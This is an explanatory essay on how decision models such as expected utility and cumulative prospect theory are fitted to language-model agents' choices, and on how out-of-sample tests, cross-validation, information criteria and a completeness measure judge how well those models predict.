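# Testing decision models of AI agents by out-of-sample prediction and completeness

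## What is a decision model of an AI agent, and what does it predict?

A decision model is a formula for predicting choices. It takes a description of the options, such as the sums of money on offer and the chance of getting each, and returns the likely choice or a probability for each option. Economists and psychologists built the best-known decision models to describe people, mostly from experiments in which volunteers chose between gambles. Researchers have recently started fitting the same formulas to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Companies also connect language models to tools that let them act for a user. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gives the example of the trading platform Robinhood, which lets customers authorise AI agents to trade through dedicated brokerage accounts.

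Here, "agent" means the system whose choices somebody wants to predict, usually a language model. AI can also be the predictor, as when a neural network trained on thousands of past choices forecasts what people or other AI systems may pick. The network's own preferences, if it has any, don't matter in that role.

### Collecting the choices

Researchers get their data by asking models to choose between options. A program then reads each reply and records the choice, a step called parsing. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) presented gambles to 20 language models. Each prompt had an introductory line, an instruction about the form of the answer, and two options labelled A and B. The plainest instruction was "Respond your choice with 'A' or 'B' only."

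Parsing replies requires care because models often add an explanation. The program that Marks and Vollberg used looked first for an answer inside a special tag, then for the last mention of "Option A" or "Option B", then for a lone letter at the end. In a companion task, where models rated outcomes with a number, the program took the last number in the reply. One model, grok-4.3, sometimes answered before explaining, so the program recorded numbers from the explanation for 25 of its 2,400 ratings. An audit of the stored replies later caught these errors. Some replies contain no usable answer. Ge and colleagues marked those as invalid and computed choice rates from the rest, which has little effect on the rates as long as such replies are rare.

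A language model can give different replies to the same prompt because it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely text, and higher settings give more variety. Researchers therefore repeat each question. Ge and colleagues asked each one ten times at temperature 1 and found that fifty repeats changed little. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked three times. The repeats give a choice rate, such as seven gambles in ten, which a decision model has to predict. Researchers cannot always control the temperature. Marks and Vollberg requested 0.5 throughout, but OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, accept only their default of 1.0, and the service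 that relayed the requests did not report which setting applied.

The order of the options also affects choices. Ge and colleagues found that models without special training in mathematical reasoning often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places. Without a correction, a preference for the first option could look like a preference for gambling. Freedman and Toni therefore showed every pair in both orders, and Marks and Vollberg put the gamble under label A in 45 of 90 problems.

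An agent can choose by taking an action as well as by answering with a letter. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave shopping agents a screenshot of a mock store page with eight products and recorded which one each agent added to the cart.

### Rules, models and features

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, sets out a scheme that covers all these cases. The goal is to predict an outcome from observable facts, called features. For a gamble, the features are its payoffs and their probabilities. A decision rule is a fixed way of getting from the features to a choice or a choice probability, such as "take the option with the higher average payoff". A decision model is a family of rules that differ only in the values of a few numbers, called parameters. Fitting the model means searching for the parameter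 values that give the smallest error on the agent's recorded choices.

Economists tend to pick small families of rules whose parameters have a meaning, such as risk aversion. Machine learning researchers, as Liang describes it, pick very large families that can take on almost any shape and are hard to interpret. In both cases, the rules can use only the features included in the model. If a shopping agent favours the top row of the page and position is not among the features, no rule in any family can capture that preference.

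### Four compact models

Expected value is the simplest of the four. Multiply each payoff x by its probability p and add up the results:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The rule is to take the option with the higher total. It has no parameters to fit.

Expected utility puts a utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the agent, in place of the payoff:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

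Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that extra money is worth less to people the more they already have. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of 20,000, but a pauper may not. Fitting the model requires choosing a shape for the utility function u. A common choice for gains is the power function u(x) = x^α, whose only parameter is α. When α = 1, the model reduces to expected value. When α is below 1, each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, and the agent is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. When α is above 1, the agent is risk-seeking. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) also tried many other shapes in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, and different shapes fit different language models best.

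Cumulative prospect theory comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, who wanted to capture regular departures from expected utility in people's choices. It changes two things. First, outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and the two have separate value functions:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

If λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than an equal gain, which is loss aversion. (The original formula allows a different exponent for losses, but the typical estimates were the same.) Second, a weighting function bends the probabilities:

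w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at the values found in people, w overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. The theory is "cumulative" because it applies w to cumulative probabilities. The weight on a gain is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing strictly better. For a loss, the same rule uses the chances of doing at least that badly and strictly worse. A gamble with one prize and nothing otherwise has the value w(p) × v(x). In an experiment with 25 graduate students, Tversky and Kahneman found median values of 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ with gains and 0.69 with losses. The parameters must be estimated separately for a language model. Papers also use the theory's name for different formulas. Marks and Vollberg's version has no probability weighting, and their gambles, all at even odds, could have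 revealed w at only one probability.

The fourth model suits options that are not gambles. A weighted sum of attributes gives each attribute a of an option a fixed weight b:

V = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ

In one setting, Freedman and Toni had the language model choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1. If drug A is two levels better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and otherwise equal, its lead over drug B is twice the efficacy weight minus the safety weight. Allouah and colleagues used price, average rating, number of reviews, promotional badges and position on the page as attributes. With fixed weights, enough of one attribute can always make up for a lack of another, so this family of models cannot exactly represent a rule like "take the cheapest product with at least four stars".

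### From a difference in value to a probability

Each of these models puts a value on every option. An agent that always took the higher value would give the same answer every time, and language models often do not. Researchers therefore add a last step, the logistic function, which turns the difference in value between options A and B into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(V_A − V_B)))

If the two options have equal value, the probability of choosing A is 50%. As A's value rises above the other option's, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. The parameter s is the agent's sensitivity to differences in value. When s is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when s is very large, it almost always chooses the better option. Several papers call s the "inverse temperature", but s is fitted to the agent's choices and is different from the sampling temperature. Raising the sampling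 temperature would probably lower s.

Choice data cannot always separate the sensitivity parameter s from other parameters. When every outcome in a choice is a loss, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies every value, so doubling λ has the same effect as doubling s, and no amount of data from such choices can distinguish the two. Ge and colleagues therefore dropped λ from their main model and fitted separate sensitivities for gains and losses.

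With more than two options, the probability that the agent picks a given option is e^V for that option divided by the sum of e^V over all of them, with the sensitivity absorbed into the weights. Allouah and colleagues estimated a weight of about 4.9 per star of average rating for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. An extra tenth of a star multiplies a product's odds by e^0.49, or about 1.63. If the agent used to pick a product 10% of the time, it would now pick it about 15% of the time.

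Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 40 and a gamble that pays 100 with a 50% chance and nothing otherwise. Under expected value, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than 40, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the gamble. Under a risk-averse utility with α = 0.5, which is the square root, the sure 40 is worth √40 ≈ 6.3 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the sure 40. An agent with this utility would be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 25, since √25 is also 5.

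The prediction flips at an α of about 0.76, so one choice of the sure 40 shows, at most, that α is below that. Estimating α precisely takes many problems with different amounts, and problems where the options are nearly equal in value help most. Marks and Vollberg aimed to set the sure amount within 20% of the gamble's expected value in half of their choices between a gamble and a sure gain or loss.

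Cumulative prospect theory with the median human parameters also predicts choosing the sure 40, but narrowly and for a different reason. Its value function alone would favour the gamble (28.8 against 25.7). But the weighting function gives the 50% chance a weight of only about 0.42, which lowers the gamble's value to 24.2, equivalent to a sure payment of about 37. Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers valued a 50% chance of $100 at a median of $36.

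Each model gives a probability once s has a value. Expected value with s = 0.1 predicts a 73% chance that the agent chooses the gamble, while the square-root utility with s = 1 predicts 21%. The two values of s are not comparable, because one multiplies units of money and the other multiplies square roots of money.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the agent takes the gamble in three repeats out of ten. There are three usual ways to score the two predictions.

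The share correct is the fraction of choices in which the agent picked the option to which the rule gave the higher probability. Expected value favours the gamble and is right three times in ten, while the square-root rule is right seven times in ten. Squared error is the squared gap between prediction and outcome. Computed on choice rates, as Ge and colleagues do, it is (0.73 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.19 for expected value and (0.21 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.008 for the square-root rule, and lower is better. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to the agent's actual choice, averaged over choices. It is 1.01 for expected value and 0.63 for the square-root rule, while a constant guess of 50% would score 0.69.

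All three scores favour the square-root rule in this case, but they can rank rules differently when the rules differ in confidence. The share correct does not reflect confidence. If an agent gambles nine times in ten, predicting a 55% or a 90% chance of gambling gives the same share correct, though the 90% prediction does far better on the other two scores. Log loss penalises confident misses very heavily. Suppose one rule puts 99.9% on an option in each of ten problems and is right in nine, while another puts 80% on an option each time and is right in eight. The first rule does better on share correct (90% against 80%) and on squared error over single choices (0.10 against 0.16). It does worse on log loss (0.69 against 0.50), where it barely beats a constant guess of 50%. Log loss is infinite for a rule that gives zero probability to something the agent then does.

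Which score to trust depends on the use. Someone who wants to know only which option is likelier to be picked can rely on the share of correct predictions, while a seller estimating market share needs accurate probabilities. The share of correct predictions also depends on how ties are counted. When a gamble and a sure sum have the same expected value, the expected-value model predicts exactly 50%, and Marks and Vollberg counted such ties as predictions of the gamble. Most of their language models took the sure option in those cases, so this convention lowers the expected-value model's score.

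Some researchers also report the correlation between predicted and observed choice rates, which measures whether the two rise and fall together across problems. Ge and colleagues relied mainly on this measure, which can also rank fits differently than squared error does. They fitted the same prospect-theory model to seven leading language models and to a pool of human volunteers. On gambles with stated odds, the fit to the humans had the second-lowest squared error of the eight but only the fifth-highest correlation. This is probably because the human choice rates were less extreme, which keeps squared errors small even when a model misses some of the variation across problems.

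### What a fitted rule is good for

When we call a language model risk-averse, we predict something about its next choices. If the square-root utility is right for the agent above, the agent will usually choose a sure 30 over the same gamble, and the gamble over a sure 20, even though it has not been offered either choice. A customer who lets such an agent trade would want to know this. Such predictions are also useful to sellers. Allouah and colleagues calculated from their fitted weights that a product rated a tenth of a star higher could cost about a third more and be just as attractive to Claude Sonnet 4.

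None of this requires the agent to compute square roots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes expected utility as an account of how people should choose from its use as a merely predictive theory, which may get the choices right and the mental process wrong. A predictive theory must still predict choices well, and Wang and colleagues complain that many studies infer a risk attitude from a fitted utility curve without closely checking how well the curve predicts the model's choices. They checked predictions on choices left out of the fitting. For one reasoning model, a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the best utility function they could find predicted about 60% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

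## Why is a good fit to known choices weak evidence?

Wang and colleagues were right to leave some choices out of the fitting, because a rule can reproduce every choice used to set its parameters and still be useless for predicting the next one. This is called overfitting, and it happens when the fitting adjusts the parameters to accidents in the data as well as to the agent's regular behaviour.

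### Fitting coin flips

Suppose an agent answers 20 problems by flipping a coin, with heads for the gamble and tails for the sure sum. A researcher fits a rule that has one free setting per problem, either "gamble" or "sure sum", and sets each one to match the recorded choice, so the rule gets all 20 right. Then the agent answers 20 new problems. The rule has no settings for these, so the researcher might reuse the setting from the most similar old problem. Any way of reusing the old settings will be right about half the time, because the agent is still flipping a coin. The rule's average squared error rises from 0 on the old problems to about 0.5 on the new ones, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting a 50% chance of the gamble.

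Researchers would not openly propose such a rule, but they can get a similar effect by trying many rules and reporting only the best. Suppose they try 100 rules that have no parameters and are unrelated to each other and to the agent. Each rule gets about 10 of the 20 coin flips right on average, but there is an 88% chance that the best one gets at least 15. The reported rule would then fit pure noise at least 75% of the time.

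The risk of overfitting shrinks as the number of choices grows relative to the number of parameters. When a researcher fits a well-behaved model with k parameters to n independent choices, the log loss on those choices understates the log loss on new ones by about k/n. With two parameters and 1,000 choices, that is 0.002, which is tiny compared with the log loss of 0.69 from always guessing 50%. Liang says that out-of-sample tests are essential for neural networks but not strictly necessary for economic models with just a few parameters. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* that when data are scarce, a simpler family of rules may predict better than a richer one, even if the simpler one leaves out something real.

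### Could the fit have failed?

But a good fit can be weak evidence even when a model has few parameters. The psychologists Roberts and Pashler (2000) argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit doesn't show three things a reader needs to know: how many outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether the theory would have fitted any other plausible result just as well.

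Suppose a language model faces 50 choices between a gamble and a sure gain equal to the gamble's expected value, and takes the sure gain every time. Expected utility fits these choices perfectly with any α below 1, but so does the rule "never take a risk". If the language model had gambled every time, expected utility would have fitted perfectly with an α of 1.5. Only a mixture of choices would have counted against expected utility, and a low sensitivity s could have explained even that. The perfect fit is therefore very weak evidence for expected utility, even though there is no overfitting.

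Roberts and Pashler added that they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to progress in psychology. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, among them Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that in Kepler's case it was clear which data would have contradicted the theory, and that the three examples from psychology were flawed. This answer makes the historical claim hard to refute, since almost any successful theory can be said to have risked failure. Regardless of this history, a theory should have to survive a test it might plausibly have failed, a requirement Vanpaemel (2020) states in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*. Researchers can fit a model to simulated behaviour to see how wide a range of behaviour it can fit. They can also test its predictions of choices that were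 not used to fit it.

### Ten-fold cross-validation

The simplest version is to fit the model to some of the problems and score it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this so that every problem serves for both purposes. With 200 problems and ten groups, called folds, it goes like this:

1. Shuffle the problems and deal them into ten folds of 20.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the agent's choices in the other 180 problems.
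3. Freeze the parameters, predict the choices in the first fold, and record the error.
4. Set the second fold aside instead, fit the model again from scratch, and continue until each fold has had its turn.
5. Average the ten errors.

Every problem gets a prediction from a fit that never used it. The ten errors are not independent, however, because any two fits share 160 of their 180 problems.

Each fold contains two of the coin-flipping agent's 20 problems. The rule with one setting per problem fits all of the other 18 each time, then predicts one of the two held-out problems correctly on average. It should get about 10 out of 20 in total, but it will get 14 or more by chance about 6% of the time, so a convincing test needs more than 20 problems.

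Researchers make some modeling decisions outside the fitting, such as how many layers a neural network should have. If they make them by comparing scores on the held-out choices, those choices are no longer held out, and the same problem arises as when picking the best of 100 rules. The usual remedy is to make these decisions using a third set of data, the validation set. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) collected language models' decisions on 500 cases in each of three areas, including kidney disease screening. It used about 64% of the cases for training, 16% for validation and 20% for the final test.

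A rule with no fitted parameters is also a useful baseline when scored on the same held-out choices. Freedman and Toni included one that picks the option that is better on more attributes. If fitted weights do not predict the choices better than this rule does, fitting them has not helped.

### How rewordings leak

Choice data from language models come in clusters. Suppose a researcher writes 200 problems in five wordings each, records one reply to each wording, and randomly assigns 80% of the 1,000 replies to the training set and the rest to the test set. For each reply in the test set, the chance that none of the problem's other four wordings is in the training set is 0.2⁴, or about 0.16%. Almost every problem in the test set therefore also appears in the training set with a different wording.

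Suppose the agent flips a coin once for each problem and sticks to the result in every wording. A lookup table that stores the majority choice for each set of payoffs will score nearly 100% on this test, but it will be right only half the time on problems it does not contain. The researcher can prevent this by splitting the data by problem, so that all five rows of each of the 200 problems go into either the training set or the test set. The same lookup table then scores about 50%.

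The best evidence on the size of the effect of leakage comes from a neighbouring field, where researchers train classifiers to read a language model's internal states. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested ways of detecting hallucinations, or false answers that a model makes up, on a set with several questions about each scientist. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. When all questions about one person were on the same side of the split, a small neural network scored 0.765 and a rival method 0.908. When questions were split at random, so that those about one person could fall on both sides, the scores were 0.904 and 0.917. The leak nearly erased the difference between the methods, though it may not explain the whole change, because the grouped scores came from cross-validation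 and the random ones from a single split. In tests of decision models, a leak would mostly help flexible predictors, because a rule with two parameters cannot memorise individual problems.

A leak can also lower a score. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) came in pairs of near-copies with opposite labels. A classifier was right 24% of the time when the rows were split at random and 56% when both members of a pair stayed on the same side of the split. The same could happen when predicting which letter an agent will answer, because an agent that sticks to the gamble when the options swap places changes its answer from A to B while the text hardly changes.

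*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that leakage between related rows had inflated results in an earlier paper and in its own earlier versions. Kirin now splits the data by question, checks the split in code, and computes margins of error by resampling whole questions, because several answers to one question are not independent evidence.

Which rows to keep together depends on what they share. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) points out that several answers to one question share its difficulty and answer format even when their texts differ. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fitted decision models to language models playing economic games. It kept all rounds and repetitions of a scenario in one fold, along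 with any scenarios that differed from it only in how much was at stake for the environment. *Not Safe for All* (2026) kept each prompt together with its five dialect versions, then searched for similar texts on the two sides of the split.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each unit to the training or test set by a fixed calculation on its name, because a split made by random shuffling changes unnoticed when the dataset grows. It also treats a surprisingly good score as a warning, as when a classifier on one of its datasets reached 0.86 where an earlier, cleaner estimate had been 0.75.

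When the predictor is a language model, its training text may include the test problems along with people's published answers, so splitting the data by problem does not guarantee an out-of-sample test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes that paraphrased or translated test questions can get past the filters meant to remove them from training data. It therefore asks models only about a geopolitical crisis that began after their training data ended.

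### Easier and harder tests

The right split depends on which choices somebody wants to predict. Splitting by row can be fine if a company will only ever put the same 200 questions to its agent, in new wordings, because a lookup table may then be all it needs. Held-out tests can be ranked roughly by difficulty, according to how far the new choices are from the old ones. The examples in this table assume the model was fitted to choices like the one between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100.

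| What is new | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reply | The same prompt again, word for word | The recorded choices were not flukes |
| The wording | "A fair coin decides whether you get 100" | The choices follow the payoffs across phrasings |
| The problem | A sure 35 or a 60% chance of 70 | The rule works between the known cases |
| The kind of outcome or attribute | Losses, or sums in the millions | The rule works beyond the known cases |
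| The setting | Buying shares for a customer | The rule carries over to another task |

A lookup table of an agent's past choices passes a test on new replies to the same questions whenever the agent is consistent. At a sampling temperature near zero, the agent nearly always repeats itself, so passing this test provides almost no evidence for a decision model.

Rewordings test the features more than the formula, since no rule that uses only payoffs and probabilities can capture an effect of wording. The order in the table is therefore not strict, because some agents may be steadier when the amounts change than when the wording does. Abels and colleagues used one description per game and one wording for each set of instructions, so their results can't show whether this happens.

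Erev, Ert and colleagues (2010) tested models of human choice on new problems in *A Choice Prediction Competition*. They drew 60 gambling problems at random for fitting and 60 more from the same distribution for testing. Competitors had to submit programs with fixed parameters before seeing any choices from the second set.

Abels and colleagues gave their language models 15 tasks, ten established and five new, that measure how an agent weighs its own money against other people's money and the environment. They predicted the choices in each task from a fit to the other 14. Because two tasks can offer the same payoffs in different forms, they ran a stricter version too, which removed matching payoffs from the training data. They also used parameters fitted to one game to predict choices in a different game. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008)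 reports the same kind of test with people on two gambling tasks.

### The generalisation criterion

The 2008 comparison takes its method from *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000). The researcher divides the conditions of an experiment, not the replies, into a calibration set and a generalisation set. The researcher fits each rival model to the calibration set and checks that this determines its parameters. Keeping those parameters fixed, the researcher then computes each model's predictions for the new conditions, checks that the predictions differ, and chooses the model with the smallest error. The method applies no penalty for extra parameters, because they cannot be adjusted to fit the new conditions.

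Busemeyer and Wang object that cross-validation tends to favor the most flexible model when samples are large. In the version they discuss, both halves of the data contain replies to the same conditions. With enough replies, the halves become nearly identical, so the model that fits one half best, usually the most flexible one, will also predict the other half best. This matters for language models, which can easily answer the same prompt thousands of times. Splitting the data by problem partly avoids the difficulty. Busemeyer and Wang list a random division of the conditions as a variant of their own method, but they expect a carefully chosen division to distinguish better between models.

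One of their examples concerns choices between two risky actions. They took 29 conditions from an experiment with students and simulated 2,000 choices in each, using a model whose parameters came from the students' real choices. Calibration used 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, and the test used 12 with large ones. Three models competed:

- A one-parameter model.
- A six-parameter model with flexible utilities and probability weights.
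- A two-parameter model with a wrong utility function but one correct idea, namely that choices become less predictable when the difference between the options varies more with luck.

On the calibration set, the six-parameter model had the best (lowest) AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is explained below. It scored 45, compared with 177 for the two-parameter model and 841 for the one-parameter model. But on the large payoffs, the six-parameter model had by far the largest error, at 74,216, compared with 6,420 for the one-parameter model and 272 for the two-parameter model.

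Busemeyer and Wang's example shows that a model can fit very well, even after a penalty for complexity and with 2,000 choices per condition, and still make terrible predictions just outside the fitted range. It doesn't show that theory-based models usually predict better, because they had built the correct idea into the simulation.

The method assumes that an agent's parameters stay the same in the new conditions. If a model fails, its form may be wrong, or the agent may be more cautious with large sums. Busemeyer and Wang allow a weaker version, in which researchers may refit the same number of parameters for every model in the new conditions. For a language model, a researcher might refit only the sensitivity s and keep the utilities fixed.

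### Penalties for complexity

Myung, Tang and Pitt (2009), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Computational Models*, call generalisability the preferred criterion for choosing a model. Holding choices back is not the only way to estimate it. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, use all the data for fitting and then charge for each parameter:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

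L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to all the observed choices together. Lower scores are better. A third measure, the marginal likelihood, needs no explicit penalty for flexibility. It averages the likelihood over all parameter values, weighted by how plausible each was before the data were seen. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible results, so it assigns less to each.

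For the coin-flipping agent, none of the three measures ranks the rule with 20 settings above a constant guess of 50%, even though the rule fits perfectly. The rule has a likelihood of 1, so its AIC is 40 and its BIC is 60. The constant guess has no parameters and scores 27.7 on both, where lower is better. The two tie on marginal likelihood. Only one of the 2²⁰ possible combinations of settings matches the data, so the rule's average likelihood is 1/2²⁰, the same as the likelihood of the constant guess.

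A good in-sample score that includes a penalty for model complexity can be evidence against overfitting. Busemeyer and Wang note that, with enough data, AIC and cross-validation select the same model. But the penalties depend on assumptions that a held-out test doesn't need.

One assumption behind these penalties is that the choices are independent. Suppose the agent again flips one coin per problem, but now repeats each answer ten times, giving 200 recorded choices. AIC and BIC both favour the rule with 20 settings, which still has an AIC of 40 and has a BIC of 106, while the constant guess scores 277 on both. The marginal likelihood also favours the rule, by a factor of 2¹⁸⁰. The rule does predict further repeats of the same problems, but on new problems it is still right only half the time, which a test split by problem would show. A statistician could correct the penalties by modelling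 how the repeats depend on each other, but the held-out test only requires knowing which choices come from the same problem.

AIC and BIC also measure flexibility by counting parameters, but two formulas with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they fit. For some flexible predictors, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), it isn't obvious what to count. The marginal likelihood accounts for the formula's shape but depends on the starting weights. If a researcher doubles the range of values considered for α and the added values fit badly, the marginal likelihood falls by about half, even though the best-fitting curve is the same. All three measures also require a probability for every choice. A rule such as "always take the higher average" has a likelihood of zero after a single miss, but its share of correct held-out predictions is still easy to compute.

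Held-out tests also have weaknesses. They leave fewer choices for fitting, their scores are noisy when there are few problems, and they cover only choices like the ones held out. Busemeyer and Wang therefore see the methods as complementary, and suggest using AIC or cross-validation to choose which models to put through the harder test on new conditions.

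## What share of the predictable variation does a rule capture?

A score on held-out choices shows how often a rule is wrong, but not whether another rule could do better. The best utility function that Wang and colleagues found for their small Llama model predicted about 60% of its choices. That is close to perfect if the model answers so erratically that no rule could predict more than 61%, but poor if some other rule could predict 90%.

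Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a measure called completeness that separates these cases. It places a model between a naive benchmark, such as guessing at random, and the best possible predictor that sees the same features:

Completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

All three errors are averages over held-out choices, measured by the researcher's chosen score. The model error is the error of the best-fitting rule in the model's family. The irreducible error is the error of an ideal predictor, which uses the agent's actual response tendencies for every combination of features. The numerator is therefore the model's improvement over the naive benchmark, and the denominator is the largest possible improvement. Completeness is 0% for a model that does no better than the benchmark and 100% for one that leaves only irreducible error.

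Suppose a language model chooses between gambles and sure sums. Random guessing predicts 50% of its choices correctly, a fitted expected-utility rule predicts 80%, and the ceiling for any rule using the same features is 88%. The error rates are 50%, 20% and 12%, so completeness is (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.12) = 0.30 / 0.38, or about 79%. A better formula could gain at most 8 percentage points. The remaining 12% is treated as noise, though what counts as noise in a language model is debatable. To get past 88%, a researcher would have to measure something new about each problem, such as its wording.

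Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the practical use of completeness with a bank that wants to predict which loan offers customers will accept. Its model assumes that customers care about the expected cost of the loan over its whole term. If the model is far from complete, another formula using the same facts may predict better, perhaps one in which customers look only at the initial interest rate. If the model is nearly complete, new formulas using those facts can improve predictions only slightly, so the bank should collect new facts, such as the words used in each offer.

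The bank cannot tell from the error alone which situation it is in. In another of their examples, a yes-or-no outcome depends on two features that are each 0 or 1, and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂). In the first of two possible worlds, the true probabilities are 0 with neither feature, 0.5 with either one, and 1 with both. In the second, they are 0 with neither, 0.9 with only the first feature, 0.1 with only the second, and 1 with both. The model's squared error is 0.125 in both worlds. No rule can do better in the first world, but in the second, a rule that gives the two features different weights reduces the error to 0.045. Always guessing 50% has an error of 0.25, and measured against that baseline, the model is 100% complete in the first world and 61% complete in the second.

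### The link to R-squared

R-squared is the share of the variance in an outcome that a model explains. If the score is squared error and the naive benchmark always predicts the overall average, R-squared equals the model's reduction in error divided by the naive error. The ideal predictor's R-squared is usually below 1. Dividing the model's R-squared by the ideal predictor's cancels the naive error and gives completeness. For example, a model with an R-squared of 0.30 is 75% complete if the best achievable value is 0.40, but only 33% complete if it is 0.90.

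*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, notes that R-squared is not enough by itself because an existing model's R-squared does not show the highest value achievable. Completeness also works with other scores and other benchmarks, where the ratio of R-squared values no longer applies.

### Estimating the ceiling with a lookup table

The naive error and the model error are easy to estimate by cross-validation. The irreducible error is harder to estimate because nobody has the ideal predictor, but if the data contain many responses to each problem, a lookup table comes close to it. The table has one entry per combination of features, and no theory connects the entries. Each entry is the average response in the training data if the score is squared error, or the most common choice if the score is the share of wrong predictions. The idea goes back to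 a 2017 version of the project, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*

A researcher could run ten-fold cross-validation on 10,000 replies from a language model that has answered 200 problems 50 times each. In each round, the researcher uses the nine training folds to fit the decision model and to fill the table with the agent's more common choice in each problem, then scores the naive benchmark, the decision model and the table on the remaining fold. Their average errors go into the formula.

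If the agent gambles in 70% of its replies to a problem, the table predicts the gamble and is wrong 30% of the time. A rule that uses only payoffs and probabilities makes the same prediction each time, so it must also be wrong at least 30% of the time on this problem.

This procedure splits the data by reply, so every problem appears in both the training and test data. This is necessary for the table, which has no entries for problems outside the training data, and it doesn't harm the estimate of how consistent the agent is. But it also makes the decision model's test easier. Fudenberg and colleagues split their data this way, so a high completeness in their results doesn't show that a model would predict choices in new problems equally well. For a stricter test, a researcher could hold out whole problems when scoring the decision model, and use the repeated replies to those problems only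 to estimate the ceiling.

The table also needs many responses per problem. Fudenberg and colleagues had an average of 179 per lottery, about 50 per game and 164 per coin-flip sequence in the three applications below. Liang notes that lookup tables don't suit most data from outside the laboratory, where nobody controls which problems come up or how often. With language models, it is easy to collect enough responses in a laboratory setting, since a program can ask the same question hundreds of times. But a researcher studying an agent that shops in real online stores, where prices and products keep changing, would need some other flexible predictor.

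### Lotteries, games and coin flips

All three applications concern people's behaviour. The table gives the errors and the resulting completeness. Errors are shares of wrong predictions for games and squared errors for the other two applications.

| What the model predicts | Naive error | Model error | Irreducible error (estimate) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on 50 lotteries | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
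| Choice in games, Set A | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Choice in games, Set B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Choice in games, Set C | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Eighth "coin flip" made up by a person | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

For the lotteries, 179 students in Zurich each evaluated 50 two-outcome gambles, half involving gains and half involving losses. For each gamble, they reported a certainty equivalent, the sure sum they considered just as good. The naive benchmark predicts that this sum equals the gamble's expected value. The model is cumulative prospect theory with four parameters, whose values are the same for all students.

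An error of 68.43 looks bad, but most of it comes from students who valued the same lottery differently. A rule that sees only the prizes and their odds has to predict one number for all of them. The most that a better formula could do is to remove the last 2.85 points. Two other common versions of the theory's weighting function also came out at 92%. (The standard errors on the individual figures are between 3 and 4.2, larger than the remaining gap, though part of that noise probably affects the model and the table alike.)

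A model needs information about the person to get its error well below 65.58. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, fitted prospect theory to each group, and predicted how 71 new people would value the other 45 lotteries. The estimated irreducible error was now 55.45 and the model's error was 57.14, so the model was 96% complete. Adding this information lowered the error by far more than any new formula could have.

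The games come from experiments in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and the pair of actions determines both payoffs. The task is to predict which action a player chooses the first time they play a game. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model assumes that people differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player picks the best reply to a random opponent, and players at higher levels pick the best reply to a mixture of the levels below them. One parameter sets how common each level is, and the model predicts the action that would be most common across all levels.

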